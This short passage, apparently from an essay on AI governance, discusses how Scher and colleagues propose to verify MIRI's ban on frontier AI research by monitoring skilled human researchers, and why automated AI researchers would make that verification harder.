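Scher and colleagues would verify the research ban mostly by watching people. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is plausible while people do the research. If automated researchers became widely available, anyone with enough chips could do restricted research without hiring any of those people. MIRI acknowledges that its research ban would then be harder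 to verify, which is one reason it wants the halt to begin before anyone trains such a system.
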